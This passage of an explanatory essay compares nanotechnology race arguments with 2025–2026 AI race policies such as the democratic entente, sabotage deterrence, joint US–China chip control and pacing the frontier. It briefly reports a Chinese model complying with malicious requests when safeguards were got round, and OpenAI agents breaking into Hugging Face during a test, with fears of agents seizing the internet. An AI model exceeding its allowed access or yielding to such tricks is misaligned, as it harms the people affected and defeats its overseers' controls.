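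Peterson and colleagues have a better answer for software. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its security specification, and a sound proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, provided the hardware behaves as assumed. The obstacle is that companies rarely adopt protection that slows their programs by even 3 percent. Drexler expects AI to make such software much cheaper by writing programs and proofs together. The Foresight Institute is still pursuing this approach, and in 2026 its *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* invited people to work on security, privacy and decentralised cooperation. Biology remains the harder case because nobody can prove a human body secure against a new virus.

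The Foresight authors also reply that a single controller would be dangerous. If a world authority had a 1 percent chance each year of destroying or permanently enslaving its subjects, the chance of its doing so within fifty years would also be 39 percent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk or of the risk of attack. A leader might reduce the risk of attack at first and become more dangerous later, when no one was left who could remove it.

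## The AI race arguments of 2025 and 2026

Drexler and the Foresight authors want rival powers to build their defences together. The companies and governments now developing AI are mostly competing, and people who want to manage that competition have proposed four different policies. One is for the democracies to win, another is for rivals to sabotage anyone who tries to win, a third is for the United States and China to control the technology jointly, and the fourth is for the leader to use part of its lead to slow down. All four have forerunners in the nanotechnology debate, but only the proposal for joint control has a documented connection with it, and that connection is indirect.

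### A race with customers

Gubrud expected a nanotechnology race to start, with public funding, once governments saw an assembler coming. Companies started the AI race and fund it from sales and investment. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to go public, had made a profit in two successive quarters and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

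In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two races, one between about five companies and one between two superpowers. He thinks only money and physics restrain them. He supposes that four of the companies building data centres might spend as much as $9 trillion in five years. A 10 percent return would require $900 billion a year in profit, which he estimates would take $2.7 trillion in revenue. Companies with commitments that large would be under pressure to keep going even without a foreign rival, as Joy had warned in 2000.

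Selling access to an AI model also shortens its developer's lead. Drexler's leading force could have sold a car made by assemblers without showing anyone how to make an assembler. But an AI company sells its model's answers, and a competitor can collect huge numbers of them and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists distillation as one reason Chinese models are only months behind American ones, along with gaps in American export controls and the talent of Chinese researchers.

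### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should win the AI race. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might bring an "eternal 1991", in which democracies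 kept the upper hand permanently.

Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit published much the same hope in 1991. In the optimistic scenario of *Unbounding the Future*, the industrial democracies hold the lead together and use export controls to keep critical technology from the remaining dictators. No document links the book to Amodei's "entente" strategy. Amodei refers to Atoms for Peace and to Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had finally triumphed. The physicist Max Tegmark notes that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, also calls the strategy the "entente", so national security thinking is its more likely source.

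The two plans treat hostile governments differently. In 1986 Drexler wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, so that none would feel driven to attack. Amodei wants the coalition to promote democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and mentioned the stronger view that people cannot accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful. He reasons that dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and AI would end that dependence. Drexler had made the same argument about assemblers and AI. The fear is reasonable, but a ruler who expects the coalition to end his rule has little to lose by trying to stop it first.

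By May 2026 Anthropic wanted American policy to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cited an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

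Anthropic also argues that a large lead is safer. If Chinese companies catch up or follow closely, it expects developers on both sides to release models faster and test them less, and governments to avoid rules that might slow development. Drexler wanted a comfortable lead for the same reason. As evidence that Chinese developers take less care, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show a difference in care, but not that close competition causes carelessness.

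The strategy may also increase enmity enough to cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so doubling both leaves the leader no safer. A critic in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and both end up arming. Gubrud had described the same problem arising from peacetime stocks of replicators. Amodei has kept to the plan. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, his later policy essay centres on a "trusted coalition" of the United States and its allies.

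### Doubts about a decisive lead

AI can protect democracies from conquest, or let them contain a nuclear-armed autocracy, only if it matters even when both sides have nuclear weapons. Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a very capable AI might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a country might be taken over through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He isn't sure any of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

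James Fearon, a political scientist, had already argued the opposite in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in an extremely complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concluded that even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear peer. He worried more that AI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and help people subvert whole societies.

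The ways of escaping deterrence that Gubrud described in 1997 all required assemblers. A leader in AI has only ordinary factories, which strengthens Fearon's case. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's point about propaganda, because Fearon also fears mass subversion.

Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line at which one side wins. Yet Amodei also fears a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI helps to build the next. A lead in a contest with no end is useful but hardly worth a war, whereas if a lead can become permanent, each side has reason to take great risks to gain it or to stop a rival from doing so. American policymakers have leaned towards the view that a lead can become permanent, but have said little about what the winner would gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls of October 2022 partly to a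 fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages".

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a government to attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to turn this fear into a safeguard. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

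In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers are already in this position. They also want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors and have states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

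Writers on nanotechnology knew the threat of attack well but saw it as a danger. Drexler feared that Moscow might attack a secret Western assembler project, and Gubrud thought the temptation to strike first would make a race between equals unstable. Differences between the two technologies give Hendrycks and colleagues some support. Gubrud's replicators could double in number every 15 minutes, so a rival would have almost no time to react, and a victim could replace its losses within hours. A large data centre takes many months to build and uses as much electricity as a city, so a rival can find it in time and do lasting damage.

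MAIM still differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that brings back Gubrud's problem. A nuclear power can wait for an attack because it can still retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to guess how close the rival is. An ordinary training run may look much like a bid for dominance from outside. If a country starts 20 large training runs a year, and its rival has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking each one for such a bid and attacking, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within a year is 64 percent.

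The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger, and suggests that a fast, transparent race to AGI might be more stable than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and warns that a state may feel forced to strike first if it believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but developers who fear sabotage have good reason to keep their work secret.

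Mueller describes three ways a state can avert attacks on its AI projects. It can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by sharing the technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten when an attacker can act covertly and deny it. If hardening or hiding the facilities works well enough, MAIM fails, because the state can pursue dominance without fear of sabotage.

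Ferguson expects China to act against the supply of chips. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. His example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. It found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping, China's leader, might reasonably fear an American cyberattack in the meantime. China might then claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. If this gave China control of TSMC, it would have the advanced chips it lacks.

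Ferguson's argument is informed speculation about one man's calculations. He quotes China's security chief calling for protection against risks from frontier technologies, which shows concern but no plan to attack. Ferguson nonetheless describes the same danger as Gubrud, with a different target. Gubrud's weaker state would attack its rival's fleets or factories, but both AI superpowers depend on the same factories in Taiwan, so the weaker one might prefer to seize them. Neither Ferguson's argument nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues has a documented link to Gubrud. Hendrycks and colleagues took their model from nuclear doctrine, and Ferguson took his from Cold War history.

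### Joint control of the chips

Gubrud proposed inspection, followed by a single international security system, to address the risk of pre-emption. The nearest current equivalent is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It imagines how events might go until 2040 if the United States made only good decisions and everyone else behaved realistically, whereas the group's earlier scenarios were forecasts. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, describes its foundation as an agreement with China that works even if each side tries to cheat.

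The two governments would first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them. They would then find the existing chips, mostly by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, they would move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centres where each side could inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

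In 1986 Drexler thought this kind of control almost impossible, because neither assemblers nor AI would require rare materials, like a bomb's isotopes, that inspectors could look for. He did not foresee that the best models would need enormous numbers of chips from a handful of factories. Inspectors can count these chips, which makes Plan A more practical than any treaty on assemblers.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, China's hidden chips would amount to about one six-hundredth of the American total. But the estimate depends on how fast software improves. If better methods halved the number of chips needed for a given model every year, after six years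 the hidden 1.5 percent could do as much as all of China's chips could at the start. Plan A therefore treats the agreement as temporary. Its supporters also expect the agreement to break down eventually, as others have. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

The two countries would use the time to develop AI together at a controlled speed, raising a common limit on its abilities until the mid-2030s, when they would stop at about the level of the most gifted people. For roughly the next ten years, these systems would work in guarded data centres on making more powerful AI safe. The plan also covers economic growth, because unequal growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would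 increase about ninefold in ten years. Unlike the fixed ratio between Gubrud's rivals, this ratio would grow every year, so the plan puts AI-driven growth in special zones that all the parties monitor.

Around 2040, once the designers were very sure that AI was safe, governments would give it control of decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. People would still decide ordinary policy, but the AI would refuse a leader's order to fire missiles without reason. Drexler's 1986 missile shield had a similar purpose, since it would take no daily orders from any general. Both plans require every side to trust the builders to write the rules.

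The planners think China would accept because it shares American fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Ferguson similarly writes that the Soviet Union put off arms talks until it had caught up, whereas China needs them now because it is vulnerable. Anthropic also thinks the prospects for talks are best while the United States has a large lead, but it wants to keep that lead. Plan A would give up much of it in exchange for inspections.

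Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, doubt that states will accept the inspections. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so an inspector would see economic and military secrets together. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce a visible difference between military and civilian AI, perhaps with watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Governments might find this easier to accept, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from losing control of its AI, which is one of the main dangers Plan A addresses.

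The documented connection between Plan A and the nanotechnology debate is through Bostrom, who cited Drexler in 2005 when he described how a decisive strategic advantage might arise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote about decisive strategic advantage in 2019, and the Plan A blog post uses the term for what a secret project might win. This connection accounts for part of the fear behind Plan A. The plan's inspections have no documented source in Gubrud or Drexler, and the post's precedents are nuclear agreements. Nanotechnology appears in the post only as something AI might produce, including a 200-storey "nano-assembly plant" and, if development goes too fast, nanobots that eat the solar system in 2033.

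### Slowing down while ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democracies agree on limits, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

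Amodei went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. He still rejected a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his answer on China is that there are other ways to restrain it and that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

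Drexler gave nearly the same advice in 1986, except that he hoped to use the time to build shields, while Amodei hopes to use it to make AI itself safe. No document shows that Amodei took the idea from Drexler, and people who have worked for years in a competitive industry could easily arrive at it themselves.

Amodei's method of influencing other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top", has a closer parallel in the Foresight Guidelines. Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits people who admire the practice, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Foresight also relied on voluntary example and wanted careless developers to be at a disadvantage, but few people were competing for jobs in assembler design. Amodei admits that the method works better for a leading company, and that leading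 speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore joining the race to superintelligence to improve safety standards that he considers far too low.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time Anthropic's actions would gain. In its reply, Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, it estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this slightly too low. Six weeks is 42 days, so each day gained costs between 14 and 21 days of delay. The return is small because the company's other research continues. Waiting before using a new model for research gains more, since it interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI development:

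| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout. Even so, neither waiting period gains the year or two that Amodei wanted.

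By Amodei's own figures, American restraint alone is also not enough, because a lead of six to 12 months cannot cover a year or two of extra work unless China slows down as well. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research now and seek a deal with China. Under his plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

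Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the American lead over China in months understates the advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China had one unit and used half of it for research, the United States could match that research and still have 8.5 units for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China. Slowing down would also give the United States time to protect its models from spies, who might otherwise erase its lead overnight.

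However, the nine units belong to competing companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times faster (roughly the square root of 3.5). If China pooled its one unit and five American companies split the nine equally, each company would have only 1.8 times China's computing power, and by the same rule its research would be about 1.3 times faster. The argument is strongest if the American companies slow down together, which may require government help. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without it.

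Outsiders also have to trust what a company says about its own restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Karpf, writing after the September essay, objected to letting a company that was winning the race and about to sell shares set the pace for everyone. Embedded evaluators who were free to publish their findings could settle the commenter's question, but not Karpf's objection, which is about who has the authority to decide.

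### Where the US–China talks stand

In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged them to use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss slowing down.

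A hotline would help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and each government had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate, but it would not show either government how close the other was to a decisive lead. Plan A would begin by placing inspectors from each country in the other's data centres, which would go much further than a hotline and a dialogue.
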